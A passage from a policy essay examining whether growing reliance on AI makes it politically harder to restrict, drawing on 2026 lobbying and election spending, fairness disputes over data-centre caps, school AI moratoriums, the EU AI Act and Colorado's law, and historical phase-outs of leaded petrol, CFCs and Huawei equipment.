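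White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by the two industries had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called. That figure is weak evidence about AI alone because it also reflects the cryptocurrency industry's spending. Election results are also an incomplete measure of influence, since a state legislator who watched a super PAC spend $8 million against Bores may decide not to write an AI bill, and no one would record that decision.

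Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, but its total resources are hard to establish. The group said that it and its affiliates raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, NOTUS reported, while the super PAC's own federal filing showed $50.3 million. Some of the rest may have gone to nonprofits that don't have to name their donors. One of these, Build American AI, organises what it presents as grassroots opposition to stricter rules, according to White's newsletter, Citation Needed. This is closer to Uber's method, but there was little sign in the election of a large group of AI users who vote to protect their tools.

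### Who speaks for small firms

The Connected Commerce Council, whose figures on AI use are much higher than the Census Bureau's, campaigns in the name of small businesses. In 2022 Politico reported that Google and Amazon were funding it. The Council had listed about 5,000 small businesses as members on its website but had removed the list by then. Politico contacted 70 of those businesses, and 61 said they were not members. Many had never heard of the Council.

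The Council's director at the time, Rob Retzlaff, replied that every member had signed up at an event, online or through a colleague. He denied "astroturfing", or disguising a corporate campaign as a grassroots one. Both accounts could be true, since an owner who signs a sheet at a free workshop may not remember joining. Politico's findings are four years old and don't show who belongs to the Council now.

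The Connected Commerce Council's AI campaign page features Sarah Wells, who sells breast pump bags and uses AI to edit photographs, improve product listings and help with customer service. Her tools include Google's and Amazon's. She may well rely on them, but the Council chose which owners to feature, and the page doesn't include any who do well without AI or worry about it.

The Council points out that 38 states adopted nearly 100 AI laws in 2025 and argues that small firms can't afford lawyers to keep track of them all. This is a reason to want uniform rules, which a strict national law could provide as well as a lenient one. It is different from a complaint about losing a tool, which is the kind that matters for the political claim.

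The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, made a similar argument to the New York City Council in October 2026. In written testimony on ten AI bills, Tomkowitz (2026), a senior director at the Chamber, warned that small businesses need to use AI "without navigating unnecessary regulatory complexity". To support this, he cited a Chamber report in which most of New York's small businesses said they worried about a patchwork of state rules. That finding is about state laws in general, so it doesn't show what small firms think of the city's bills.

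The Chamber objected most clearly to a bill that would require an outside body to validate AI systems before anyone could market, sell or deploy them. It argued that the bill did not properly distinguish dangerous systems from everyday software, and proposed risk assessments and documentation instead. It also opposed lawsuits by individuals and bounties for whistleblowers, and suggested that the RAISE Act might make some of the bills unnecessary. It supported emergency planning and legal protection for employees who report dangers in good faith.

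The Chamber says most of its members are small businesses, but large ones provide much of its money. The New York Times reported in 2010 that 45 donors gave nearly half of the Chamber's $140 million in contributions in 2008. The testimony may still be right, since a bill that treats a shop's booking assistant like a frontier model could impose real costs on the shop for little gain in safety. But a legislator who wants to know what small firms would lose should ask them directly.

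The testimony also complicates the case for acting early. The validation bill set a condition on releasing AI systems. Such rules are supposed to be easier to pass because nobody yet relies on the systems they would hold back, but the Chamber still cited the needs of small firms in opposing the bill. Once firms rely on existing AI, lobbyists can present limits on future systems as a threat to those firms.

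### Would the lobbying exist anyway?

In *Regulating AI*, a chapter for the US National Bureau of Economic Research, Callander (2025) describes AI policy as a race between governments and a new interest group. A government can set the best rule for a familiar technology before the industry becomes powerful, but it doesn't yet know the best rule for AI. It can learn much of what it needs to know only by watching people use AI, which requires the industry to grow. As the industry grows, it gains the power to block the rule. Callander's argument gives a political reason for the second half of Collingridge's dilemma.

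In his account, an interest group's power depends on its money, public sympathy for it, where its voters live, and how many votes it can deliver through its firms, suppliers and customers. The first AI companies to gain this power could also use it against competitors, by lobbying for technical standards that suit their own approach. He suggests giving an independent agency authority over AI in advance, or keeping the richest AI companies separate from those that employ many people and have public sympathy. Rivalry within the industry could also help, because companies would reveal more to legislators about the technology's risks.

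The chapter is a short theoretical argument and doesn't measure how fast political power grows. The 2026 elections only partly fit that argument. AI companies had plenty of money but little public sympathy, and they were divided, as Callander hoped they would be. Under his theory, regulators would have more trouble if voters came to depend on AI and sympathise with the industry.

Industries also lobby when hardly anyone depends on them. Callander's own example is the cryptocurrency industry, which became the largest political contributor in the 2024 US elections although few Americans needed cryptocurrency for their work. Bloomberg Government's *AI Kingpins Adopt Crypto's Playbook in Bid to Get Allies Elected* (2026) reported that Leading the Future's donors copied that strategy. In California in 2024, much of the technology industry fought SB 1047, which would have required documentation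 and safety reviews for the most advanced models but would not have taken away any tool that people were using. The governor vetoed it. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, quotes a letter in which eight Democratic members of Congress warned of the bill's effect on California's "innovation economy".

The presence of lobbyists is therefore no evidence that dependence makes AI hard to restrict. Better evidence would come from comparing rules that cost companies about the same but differ in whether they take away something people use. If legislators backed down more often on the rules that do, dependence would be adding to the companies' own influence. Nobody has made this comparison for AI. Lobbyists have begun to talk more about small firms that use AI, as one would expect if dependence were growing, but they would also do this if small firms were the most sympathetic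 clients they could find.

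## When a restriction becomes a dispute about fairness

Lobbyists may speak for small firms or disabled workers because those groups attract sympathy, but the complaint can still be true. When opponents call a restriction unfair, a government has to work out whether they are right and what would make it fairer. The objection usually takes this form:

1. The restriction makes AI more expensive or takes it away.
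2. The people with the poorest fallback lose most.
3. Those people are already disadvantaged.
4. The restriction is therefore unfair.

Whether a restriction raises prices depends on what kind it is and on how its cost is ultimately divided among groups, regardless of which group the law binds. A developer that has to test a model before release may pass the cost on to customers, or its shareholders may absorb it if rivals keep prices down. A limit on training leaves the prices of existing models unchanged. Even a cap on data centres might only make prices fall more slowly, because chips and software keep improving.

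Losing access to AI hurts people with poor alternatives the most only if they were already using it. Suppose a city hospital has interpreters on its staff and a rural clinic has none. If both use an AI interpreter and a regulator withdraws it, the clinic loses far more. If the clinic never bought one, it loses only the chance to buy one later. The smallest American firms use AI much less than large ones do, so a restriction might do serious harm to each small firm that uses AI but rather little to small firms as a group. For example, if 10% of small firms used AI and each user lost 10 units, the average loss across all small firms would be 1 unit. If 40% of large firms used it and each user lost 4 units, the average across all large firms would be 1.6.

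People who lack a good alternative to AI are often disadvantaged, but some are well off. The owners of a two-person dental practice may be prosperous and still lack one. A blind lawyer may earn more than most of the people a restriction protects and still have no good substitute for software that describes images to her.

The conclusion also needs more than these three premises. Hygiene rules add proportionally more to the price of a meal from a street stall than to a restaurant dinner, but they protect the stall's customers from food poisoning. An unequal burden is unfair only if the people who bear it get too little of the benefit and nobody compensates them. Even then, dropping the rule is right only if there is no better way to fix the unfairness.

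### A flat cost and who pays it

Suppose a safety rule costs every firm that uses AI a flat €20,000 a year. That is 5% of revenue for a firm earning €400,000 and 0.005% for one earning €400 million. If the small firm has a 10% profit margin, the rule takes half its profit, and its owner has a real grievance.

The grievance is about the flat charge, though, and a government could collect the same money differently. If the rule covers 1,000 of the small firms and 10 of the large ones, the total cost is €20.2 million and the firms' combined revenue is €4.4 billion, so a levy of about 0.46% of revenue would pay for the same safety work.

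| | Firm earning €400,000 | Firm earning €400 million |
|---|---|---|
| Flat cost | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Flat cost as a share of revenue | 5% | 0.005% |
| Cost under the levy | about €1,840 | about €1.84 million |

Large firms would object to a levy on revenue, and it would charge some of them for risks they hardly create. It is often better to move the duty to the developer. If a developer can test a model once for €2 million on behalf of a million business customers, the cost is €2 per customer.

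Exempting small firms would also spare them the cost, but it would leave their systems untested, whereas paying for their tests would keep that protection. The lack of testing hardly matters for a hairdresser's booking assistant, but it matters a great deal if a company with five employees offers a powerful model without safeguards, because the damage a model can do does not depend on the size of the company.

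A levy cannot solve every case. A deaf employee who loses automatic captions benefits from the money only if it pays for a human captioner who is available when her meetings start.

### Sound claims and borrowed ones

People who dislike a rule for their own reasons may fight it by arguing that it is unfair to another group. A legislator can test this claim by asking who would lose, what alternative they would have, how much worse off it would leave them, and whether they would accept compensation instead.

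The answers should name people who use the system and estimate how much they would lose even after switching to the best alternative. A shopkeeper who would go back to last year's software has a weaker claim than a clinic that would have to turn patients away. The question about compensation is the most revealing. A shopkeeper who objects mainly to the expense should be content if someone else pays it. If he would accept compensation but his trade group still insists on repeal, the group probably wants something else.

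People can refuse compensation in good faith. The blind lawyer may value her independence more than any sum a government would offer, and a small firm may doubt that the payments would last beyond the next budget. A borrowed claim can also be correct, so it is worth checking.

### Data-centre limits

American counties and cities have begun to limit new data centres, mainly over electricity bills, noise and water. Prince George's County in Maryland stopped issuing permits to build them after more than 20,000 people signed a petition, according to Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026). A government that capped data centres for AI safety instead would face the same arguments.

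Jamison and Haak (2026) make the equity argument in *The AI Backlash Will Hurt the People Politicians Want to Help*, written for the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. They argue that if data centres become harder to build, AI will become more expensive, and the people politicians want to protect will lose most. EconoTimes' *Data Center Restrictions Could Raise AI Costs for Vulnerable Groups, Small Firms* (2026) summarises their examples: AI helps doctors monitor rural and low-income patients remotely, some racial minorities use chatbots more often and for more purposes than white Americans do, and small firms use AI in place of specialist staff.

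Some of their figures are less useful than they look. They say 99% of Americans use AI-enabled products each week, but this includes video streaming, navigation apps and social media, most of which would keep running in existing data centres. They also say about 80% of small businesses use AI, but fewer than 20% of the smallest firms tell the Census Bureau they do.

The rural patients are the most persuasive example, and the size of their loss matters. Imagine a clinic that pays $3,000 a year for monitoring software, and that computing makes up a fifth of the price. If a cap raised the cost of computing by 30%, the clinic would pay $180 more a year. An annual grant of $180 would settle its complaint. The loss would be much larger if computing became so scarce that the vendor dropped its small customers.

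Residents also object on grounds of fairness, saying that households are paying for other people's AI. Much of the evidence comes from PJM, which runs the power grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. PJM holds auctions that pay power plants to be available at peak times, and customers cover the cost. *Are Data Centers Raising New Jersey's Electric Bills?* (Tuvel, 2026) reports that the auction price rose from $28.92 to $269.92 per megawatt-day for the year that began in June 2025, and that household bills in New Jersey rose by 17% to 20%. PJM's independent market monitor attributed 63% of the price increase, about $9.3 billion across the region, to data centres. By July 2026, the monitor had linked data centres to nearly half of the $63.6 billion in charges from four auctions, according to *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (Howland, 2026). *Pennsylvania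 Activists Urge Lawmakers to Help Curb Soaring Electric Bills* (Hurdle, 2026) reports that the industry denies causing higher bills.

The arithmetic of the flat cost applies to households too. A 20% rise on a bill of $100 a month adds $240 a year. If data centres caused 63% of that, they cost the household about $150, which is 0.75% of an income of $20,000 and 0.075% of an income of $200,000. (Richer households usually use more electricity, so the real gap is somewhat smaller.)

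But blocking a nearby data centre does little for the residents who want it blocked. Tuvel describes a study of 22,834 ZIP codes from 2014 to 2024 in which typical monthly bills were about $2.09 higher near a data centre, but the difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other factors. The data end before the jump of June 2025. The two findings are consistent because PJM spreads its charges over the whole region, so a data centre in Virginia can raise bills in New Jersey. *Data centers and your electric bills* (Sherman, 2026), written for an Illinois consumer group that blames data centres for higher bills, also warns that stopping a local project won't protect residents from them.

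A local ban also has little effect on the rural clinic. Both equity claims become stronger when the limit covers a whole region or country. A local ban most directly affects people who would have worked at the site or benefited from its taxes. NetChoice, a trade group for large technology companies, says in *New York’s Data Center Moratorium Would Shut Out the Communities* that a typical site would bring 300 permanent jobs. Virginia's legislative researchers found about 50 in a typical building, so the community's loss may be much smaller than NetChoice suggests.

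The two sides agree more about who should pay for data centres than about whether to build them. Jamison and Haak both accept that data centres should pay their own costs. In August 2026 PJM proposed that, from June 2027, large new users that don't secure their own generating capacity should lose power first when the grid is under strain. These users would also no longer push up the auction price for everyone else. Chilsen (2026), in *PJM enlists states in plan to hold Big Tech accountable*, welcomed the plan on behalf of the same Illinois consumer group, though it needed federal approval and help from the states. If the plan works, it would address much of the complaint about bills without the need for a cap. Anyone proposing a cap for safety would then have to justify it by the danger of the AI itself.

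### AI in New York and Los Angeles schools

In September 2026 the two largest American school districts stopped most of their pupils from using generative AI at school. New York City imposed a one-year moratorium covering nearly 600,000 children, from its classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade (about age 14). High-school pupils there may use AI only in approved courses and pilots. Los Angeles blocked generative AI on district laptops and tablets for pupils of every age, an estimated 378,000 in all, according to Dale in *LAUSD students barred from AI use*.

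Critics immediately raised concerns about fairness. Janice Jackson, who used to run Chicago's public schools, told Axios that technology has many benefits for pupils with special needs and those learning English, and that schools shouldn't throw these away (*AI backlash comes to the classroom*, 2026). *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* (Gould, 2026) reports that others argued the city was depriving children of skills they would need after graduation.

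A disabled pupil who cannot follow a lesson without an AI tool has a strong claim to keep it. The loss would be large, the school may not have a human helper to replace the tool, and money would not let the child read the worksheet. New York City Public Schools' *A Note from Chancellor Samuels* includes a policy exemption for assistive technology that a pupil receives under an individual disability plan. The city must by law provide this technology whatever its AI policy. English learners also keep access to "necessary tools", but less securely. They have no comparable individual plan unless they are also disabled, so much depends on what schools consider necessary.

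The claim about future skills is weaker. A ten-year-old who doesn't use a chatbot this year can learn to use one later, and New York requires every high-school pupil to take two 45-minute lessons on AI. The mayor, Zohran Mamdani, said he had yet to see a study, apart from industry-sponsored ones, showing that AI helps younger pupils (NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Holds Press Conference* (2026)). That doesn't prove AI has no benefit, and Axios describes the research as mixed, with some studies finding that AI tutors improve learning and others linking AI-written essays to weaker critical thinking.

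News reports by Dale and by Blume (2026), in *LAUSD Adopts Moratorium on Student AI Use*, mention no exception to the Los Angeles moratorium for disabled pupils or English learners. Special-education law protects disabled pupils' right to technology that helps them in class, and the district gives devices such as text-to-speech iPads to more than 3,000 of them, according to LAist, a local public radio newsroom. But the district's filter blocks any website or app it classes as an AI tool, and Klein (2026) points out in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything* that some translation and read-aloud programs now contain generative AI. An exemption in either city helps a child only if staff can identify the programs it covers and keep them running.

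Los Angeles also left a gap that favours richer families. Its block applies to district devices and accounts, so a pupil with a laptop at home can still ask a chatbot for help, while a classmate whose only computer belongs to the district cannot. Whether the classmate loses anything depends on how they used the chatbot. In a poll that Axios cites, 55% of teachers said pupils mostly use AI as a shortcut to avoid work. A pupil who stops doing that may learn more, in which case D, the measure of dependence, is negative.

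The school bans don't fit well with the idea that restrictions become harder as use spreads. Mills Rodrigo (2026) reports in *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* that both districts blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and moved away from those bans during 2023. They gave up the early bans when hardly anyone depended on ChatGPT, then imposed broader ones more than three years later. In Los Angeles, administrators acted on their own authority. The board members who learned of the moratorium at a committee meeting were surprised but did not object, and parents who had come to demand one thanked them.

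However, pupils cannot vote, and their parents led the campaign. Both cities also exempted teachers, who have unions and might have fought hardest to keep using AI.

### Small firms in the EU and Colorado laws

The EU's AI Act, passed in 2024, places heavy duties on developers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They must manage risks, document how the system works and make human oversight possible. These requirements were originally set to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, and in May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to delay them until 2 December 2027 for most such systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys.

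The original Act already made allowances for small firms. For most breaches, the maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, but for a small firm it is the lower of the two. A small firm with a turnover of €400,000 therefore risks at most €12,000 for such a breach. Small firms can also file simpler documents and get priority in official test programmes. The 2026 changes extend several of these concessions to companies with up to about 750 staff.

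Much of the delay happened because the standards were not ready. European standards bodies were supposed to turn the Act's general duties into technical instructions by 2025, and they were late. A company that followed them could presume it was obeying the law. Without them, a large company can ask its legal department what the law requires, while a small one has to hire a consultant or guess. The US Chamber of Commerce made a similar argument about New York City's AI bills when Tomkowitz objected that businesses cannot estimate the cost of complying with rules nobody has written yet. The complaint is sound, but finishing the standards would resolve it.

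Lobbying also played a part. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and the AI developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Commission publicly refused, but proposed a similar delay four months later. Few of the signatories ran small firms. The delay covers companies of every size, although an argument about small firms would justify relief only for them.

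Dependence probably mattered least, because few users would have lost a tool in August 2026. The Act generally doesn't apply to high-risk systems already in use unless their developers change them significantly.

Colorado's 2024 AI law required companies to take reasonable care that AI did not discriminate when it helped decide who got a job, a loan, a home or medical treatment. It excused firms with fewer than 50 employees from several duties if they did not train the system on their own data. Governor Jared Polis signed the law with reservations, and a month later he, the attorney general and the bill's sponsor promised to shift its burden from small companies that use AI to the developers that build it. The legislature postponed the start from February to June 2026, then in May 2026 replaced the law with a narrower one that takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law requires companies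 to tell people when AI plays a part in such decisions, explain refusals, and let people correct wrong data and ask for a human review. It drops the general duty of care and the compulsory risk assessments.

Concern for small firms ended in relief for all firms. Technical standards can't explain this as they can in Europe, because Colorado's law did not wait for a standards body in the same way. Technology companies and investors had lobbied against the law from the start, the Trump administration had attacked it, and Elon Musk's company xAI had sued to block it. Reliance on AI may have added to the opposition, since employers and landlords who already used screening software would have faced new paperwork, but the law would have let them keep the software.

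If small firms had been the main worry, the state could have paid for their assessments or let them rely on the developer's. Some owners would have accepted this, but others thought the duties were too vague, and neither a subsidy nor a levy would have fixed that.

### The people whom unrestricted AI harms

The people Colorado's first law protected can also make an equity claim. An applicant rejected by software may never learn why, or even that software was involved, so she is unlikely to go to the state capitol to defend the law. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) describes the city's 2021 law on automated hiring tools as an attempt to combat discrimination by these tools. Such laws raise costs for employers, including small ones, to reduce harm to applicants, who have even less say in policy.

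Health care has produced one of the clearest measurements of this harm. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) examined software that selected patients for extra help based on how much they were predicted to cost, not how ill they were. Because the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white ones, the software ranked them as healthier. Correcting the error would have raised the Black share of patients selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. This was older predictive software, not a chatbot, but it bears on the argument that restricting AI in medicine would hurt minorities, because it shows that patients who would gain from working software can be harmed when nobody has checked it.

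Workers who lose their jobs to AI may also have poor alternatives. Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan (1993) found that long-serving Pennsylvania workers who lost their jobs in mass layoffs were still earning about 25% less five or six years later than they otherwise would have. Few American firms have so far reported cutting jobs because of AI, so this finding shows how badly displacement can hurt workers, not how much displacement AI has caused.

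Children have the least choice, since pupils can't choose a different supplier for software their school assigns. Klein reports that Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, rated Google's AI search features "unacceptable" for children, citing wrong answers and a failure to respond to signs of unsafe behaviour. Axios quoted an activist who said a parent had called today's children "the guinea pig generation".

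People can borrow these claims too. Lawyers who want to ban AI legal advice may cite the clients whom bad advice would hurt, even though many of those clients can't afford a lawyer and would otherwise get no advice. The same four questions apply, but the loss is now measured against what would happen under the restriction. For example, a tenant wrongly refused a flat by a screening program loses a home, while a rule requiring a human to review the refusal would take perhaps half an hour of the landlord's time.

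One person can also have interests on both sides of such a dispute. In 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union filed a complaint in Colorado on behalf of a deaf woman who had sought a promotion at the software company Intuit. The ACLU alleged that she had to take an automated video interview, that Intuit refused her request for human captioning, and that the feedback after her rejection advised her to practise "active listening". Intuit and the interview company, HireVue, denied the allegations. A worker like her might lose a lot from a restriction that took away automatic captions, but gain a lot from one that made employers offer a human interview.

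## How earlier entrenched technologies were restricted

New York's school moratorium and Colorado's new AI law are too recent for anyone to know whether they will last, but restrictions on older technologies have a longer record. Governments have required companies to take lead out of petrol, replace the gases in fridges and asthma inhalers, remove Huawei equipment from phone networks, and build safer cars. In each case, people or firms already relied on the technology when governments introduced the rules.

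### Leaded petrol

American refiners began adding lead to petrol in the 1920s because it was a cheap way to prevent engine knock, which happens when fuel burns too early. Doctors already knew lead was poisonous, and *Ethyl lead gas history* traces that knowledge to ancient Rome. In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a Standard Oil plant in New Jersey. Several cities banned the new fuel, its maker suspended sales, and in May 1925 the Surgeon General called a conference.

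David Rosner and Gerald Markowitz's *A "Gift of God"?* (1985) describes the conference. Industry speakers argued that the country needed the fuel, and doctors warned that it would slowly poison the public. An expert committee then examined 252 men, many of them drivers and garage workers, and reported in January 1926 that it saw no good grounds for a ban. The committee also said that harm might appear after longer exposure and asked for further research, most of which the government left to the industry.

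The committee could have acted early, when drivers would have lost little from a ban on leaded petrol. But it had no proof that small amounts of lead were harmful, and powerful companies wanted to sell the fuel. Within a few years, nearly all American petrol contained lead.

The first federal limits on leaded petrol came half a century later, and at first they had more to do with protecting catalytic converters than with health. New cars needed the converters to clean their exhaust, and lead ruins them. In 1974 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required petrol stations to sell unleaded fuel and carmakers to fit new cars with filler openings that accepted only unleaded nozzles (Newell and Rogers, 2003, *The Market-based Lead Phasedown*). Owners of older cars could keep buying leaded petrol, and demand for it shrank as they replaced their cars.

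The EPA also planned to limit the average amount of lead in each refinery's petrol from 1975, but postponed this until 1979. By then studies had linked lead in the air to lower IQ in children and higher blood pressure in adults. Small refineries made up about 60% of the total, and many lacked the equipment to make good petrol without lead. The EPA let the smallest use an average of 2.65 grams a gallon, while the general limit was 0.5.

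Small refiners and makers of lead additives still asked for relief from the rules, and in 1981 the Reagan administration, which wanted less regulation, began a review that was widely expected to weaken them. The EPA instead made the rules stricter in October 1982, as Loeb recounts in *Leading the Charge*. Health officials and environmental groups had objected to any weakening, and new evidence on children's health made it harder to defend. Some large refiners had also changed sides. They had already paid for equipment to replace lead, and Newell and Rogers explain that they now stood to gain from keeping the rules and ending the exemption for their smaller competitors.

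The EPA ended the exemption in mid-1983 but let refineries trade lead credits. For example, under a limit of 1.1 grams of lead per gallon, a large refinery making 10 million gallons of leaded petrol with 0.8 grams in each would use 3 million grams less than allowed. It could sell the unused allowance to a small refinery making 3 million gallons, which could then use 2.1 grams per gallon. Together, the two refineries would still average 1.1 grams. Credits at first cost less than a cent a gram, so the small refinery would pay at most $30,000 to put off buying new equipment.

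Small refiners usually bought credits from large ones, so the weaker firms were paying the stronger. Newell and Rogers conclude that the small firms were still better off than under a single limit for everyone. The scheme was also hard to police. Hundreds of fuel blenders, mostly large service stations, earned credits by adding alcohol to leaded petrol, and their error-filled reports overwhelmed the EPA's computer system.

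In 1985 the EPA cut the limit to 0.5 grams, and in 1986 to 0.1, though refiners could use saved credits until the end of 1987. It still allowed 0.1 grams because some older engines needed a little lead. A complete ban followed in 1996, when hardly any leaded petrol remained.

The EPA expected the final reduction of lead in gasoline to bring $7.8 billion in benefits in 1986, at a cost of $608 million. Three quarters of the benefits would come from lower blood pressure. Even without those, the benefits would be about three times the cost.

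Regulators removed lead from petrol even though it was deeply entrenched, but circumstances made this easier. Drivers needed no new skills to use unleaded petrol, which the EPA thought cost less than 2 cents a gallon more to supply. Most of the fall in lead came from the replacement of old cars. Newell and Rogers attribute only about 36% of the fall between 1979 and 1988 to the limits on refineries. It is unclear how many small refineries the rules closed. The total number of refineries fell sharply in the early 1980s, but the government had just ended oil controls that had favoured small firms.

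The United States banned leaded gasoline for road vehicles in 1996, 71 years after the Surgeon General's conference on its dangers. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022) estimated that more than 170 million Americans alive in 2015 had been exposed to harmful levels of lead as young children. The ban could not undo the harm to their development.

### CFCs and asthma inhalers

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. By then, CFCs cooled fridges and air conditioners, and manufacturers used them to make foam and propel sprays. In 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most spray cans, for which substitutes were easy to find. Producers and users then formed an alliance to oppose wider limits. DuPont, the largest producer, began to support international limits in 1986, a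 year after British scientists reported a severe loss of ozone over Antarctica.

The 1987 Montreal Protocol first required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. As substitutes improved and evidence of ozone damage grew, governments tightened this to a complete phase-out by 1996, with some exemptions. Developing countries had until 2010, and a fund financed by richer countries helped pay for their factories to switch.

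The Montreal Protocol limited the production and trade of CFCs but let people keep equipment they already owned. A family with a CFC fridge could run it until it wore out, and its replacement kept food just as cold. Switching was harder for industrial users, but most could also find another gas or process. The treaty's gradual schedule worked partly because the damage is reversible. Scientists expect most of the ozone layer to recover by about 2040, and the Antarctic hole to close some decades later.

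Asthma inhalers were a more difficult case, because a patient who cannot breathe needs the medicine immediately. Governments therefore gave inhalers an essential-use exemption. According to *The History of Therapeutic Aerosols*, the first CFC-free inhaler for albuterol, a drug that quickly opens the airways, appeared in the United States in 1996. Others followed in 2001 and 2004. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) then banned sales of CFC albuterol inhalers after 31 December 2008, as RAPS's *FDA Ban on CFCs in Asthma Inhalers Raised Costs* reports.

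Patients could get the same drug, but at a higher price. CFC inhalers had cheap generic versions, but companies sold the new inhalers only under brand names. Dooley (2006), in *The Beat*, reported two years before the deadline that the new inhalers were in short supply and could cost up to three times as much.

Harvard Medical School's *Out of Breath and Out of Pocket* describes a study led by Anupam Jena, a Harvard physician and economist, that used the private insurance records of more than 140,000 patients to measure the ban's effects. Patients paid an average of $13.60 per prescription in 2004, $25 right after the ban, and $21 by the end of 2010. The team estimated that a $10 increase in what patients paid reduced the proportion using albuterol by 0.92 percentage points among adults and 0.54 among children. It found no effect on hospital stays, emergency visits or outpatient visits for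 asthma.

How much the ban cost a family depended on its insurer. *Impact of Copayment Changes on Children’s Albuterol Inhaler Use and Costs* compared two health plans that charged patients the higher rate for brand-name inhalers with two that kept the old generic rate. Families' costs rose by $6.11 a month in the first two plans and by 36 cents in the other two. Children's use of the inhalers did not fall.

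Neither study covered people without insurance, who had the most to lose. OINDPnews' *JAMA Internal Medicine articles on the impact of the CFC to HFA* (2015) quotes journal editors who said the price of an inhaler rose from about $13 to more than $50. Someone who paid full price and needed six inhalers a year would have spent at least $222 more annually. At the average increase for insured patients just after the ban, the same six inhalers would have cost about $68 more. The editors also accused drug companies of using the ban to raise prices.

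This last step did little for the environment. Inhalers produced less than a thousandth of all CFC emissions, according to an estimate cited by Harvard Medical School. A defender of the ban could argue that a treaty loses authority if rich countries keep their own exceptions forever, but the treaty would also have allowed a subsidy for uninsured patients.

American shops had to stop selling Primatene Mist, an inhaler available without a prescription, at the end of 2011 because it contained CFCs. A year later, a majority of the House voted to let shops sell the leftover stock, but the bill needed two thirds and failed. The people most likely to miss Primatene had a sympathetic case for an exception because they could not easily see a doctor.

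### Removing Huawei from phone networks

Huawei, a Chinese company, sold phone operators good equipment at low prices. American and British officials feared the Chinese government could use the equipment to spy or disrupt communications. In 2012, a US House committee warned operators against the company. As with TikTok, the case for acting rested mostly on what China might do in the future.

In January 2020 Britain at first only limited Huawei's role in its 5G networks, barring the company from the most sensitive parts and capping its share of the rest at 35%. Then the United States cut Huawei off from American chip technology, and British security experts concluded they could no longer vouch for its products. In July the government banned purchases of new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and ordered all Huawei equipment removed from 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to the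 UK government's *Huawei to be removed from UK 5G networks by 2027* (2020).

ISPA's *Political Monitor 10/07/2020* (2020) records that, days before the decision, BT told members of Parliament that removing all such equipment would probably cause blackouts and cost billions. Tulip Siddiq, an opposition politician, objected on grounds of fairness. In a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *UK Telecommunications* (2020), she said that blackouts would be inconsistent with the government's promise to help poorer regions, which it called "levelling up".

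The UK digital secretary, Oliver Dowden (2020), told Parliament that the year's decisions on Huawei would together delay 5G by two to three years. They would also cost up to £2 billion, according to Civil Service World's *UK 5G network faces three-year delay and £2bn extra cost*. Most people did not yet have 5G, so for them the delay postponed an improvement. The government had no plan to remove Huawei from the 2G, 3G and 4G networks they were using.

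The UK government restricted Huawei less strictly in fibre broadband, where the company had an estimated 44% of the market in 2019, than in mobile access, where it had 35%. *Proposals to issue a designation notice and designated vendor direction for Huawei* (2022) explains that operators had fewer alternative suppliers for fibre, so they could keep equipment they had already installed, even if American sanctions had affected how Huawei made it. In the same document, the government argued for intervention because the country would otherwise very probably come to depend on Huawei for both kinds of network, which would make any failure or attack more damaging.

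When the UK government legally required 35 operators to remove Huawei equipment in October 2022, operators argued about definitions and dates, but few disputed the reason for the removal. The government postponed two interim deadlines, one by eleven months and the other by three, because the original dates could have caused outages for some operators' customers (*Huawei legal notices issued*, 2022). It kept the other eight interim deadlines and the final deadline of 2027.

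The United States had less Huawei equipment, but much of it belonged to small rural carriers that could least afford to replace it. Congress promised to reimburse them under a 2020 law known in the industry as "rip and replace". It provided $1.9 billion, but the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the telecoms regulator, approved costs of $4.98 billion after reviewing the carriers' claims.

The law gave priority to carriers with up to two million customers, but the money covered only 39.5% of even their approved costs. In May 2024, the FCC (2024) told Congress that nearly 40% of participants could not finish without more money and that some might have to shut down their networks. In remote areas, these were sometimes the only mobile networks.

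Thirty-three senators had made the same complaint in a March letter (Office of Senator Heinrich, 2024). Several carriers had reported that they would cut their coverage area by more than half, and some planned to end 90% of their service in certain states. The senators called the burden on small and rural providers disproportionate, but they asked Congress for money and did not ask it to let carriers keep Huawei equipment. If the test is whether people would accept compensation, this was a sound claim about fairness.

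Some of the harm may have already happened. The head of the carriers' association said that members had shut down parts of rural networks, cutting people off from emergency calls, according to Inside Towers' *CCA’s Donovan Urges 118th Congress to Prioritize Fully Funding ‘Rip & Replace’*. He was lobbying for funds and gave no count in that article, so the scale is uncertain. The delays are better documented. The Senate Commerce Committee noted that the FCC had granted 139 extensions by November 2024, 118 of them at least partly because of the funding shortage.

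In December 2024 Congress let the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion. Carriers with up to two million customers then received their full approved costs and a new deadline of May 2026. By June they had certified the work complete for 53 of 126 applications, according to the FCC's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Nearly Half of Rip and Replace Projects Done, FCC Tells Congress* (2026) put the number at 13 in December 2025. A lack of money had clearly been a large part of the problem, but most projects were still unfinished. About 35% of the carriers that sent updates reported trouble getting new equipment, and others lacked workers or permits. In September the FCC repaid the loan with money from an auction of radio frequencies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Returns $3.08 Billion to Treasury after Spectrum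 Auction Pays Off Rip-and-Replace* (2026).

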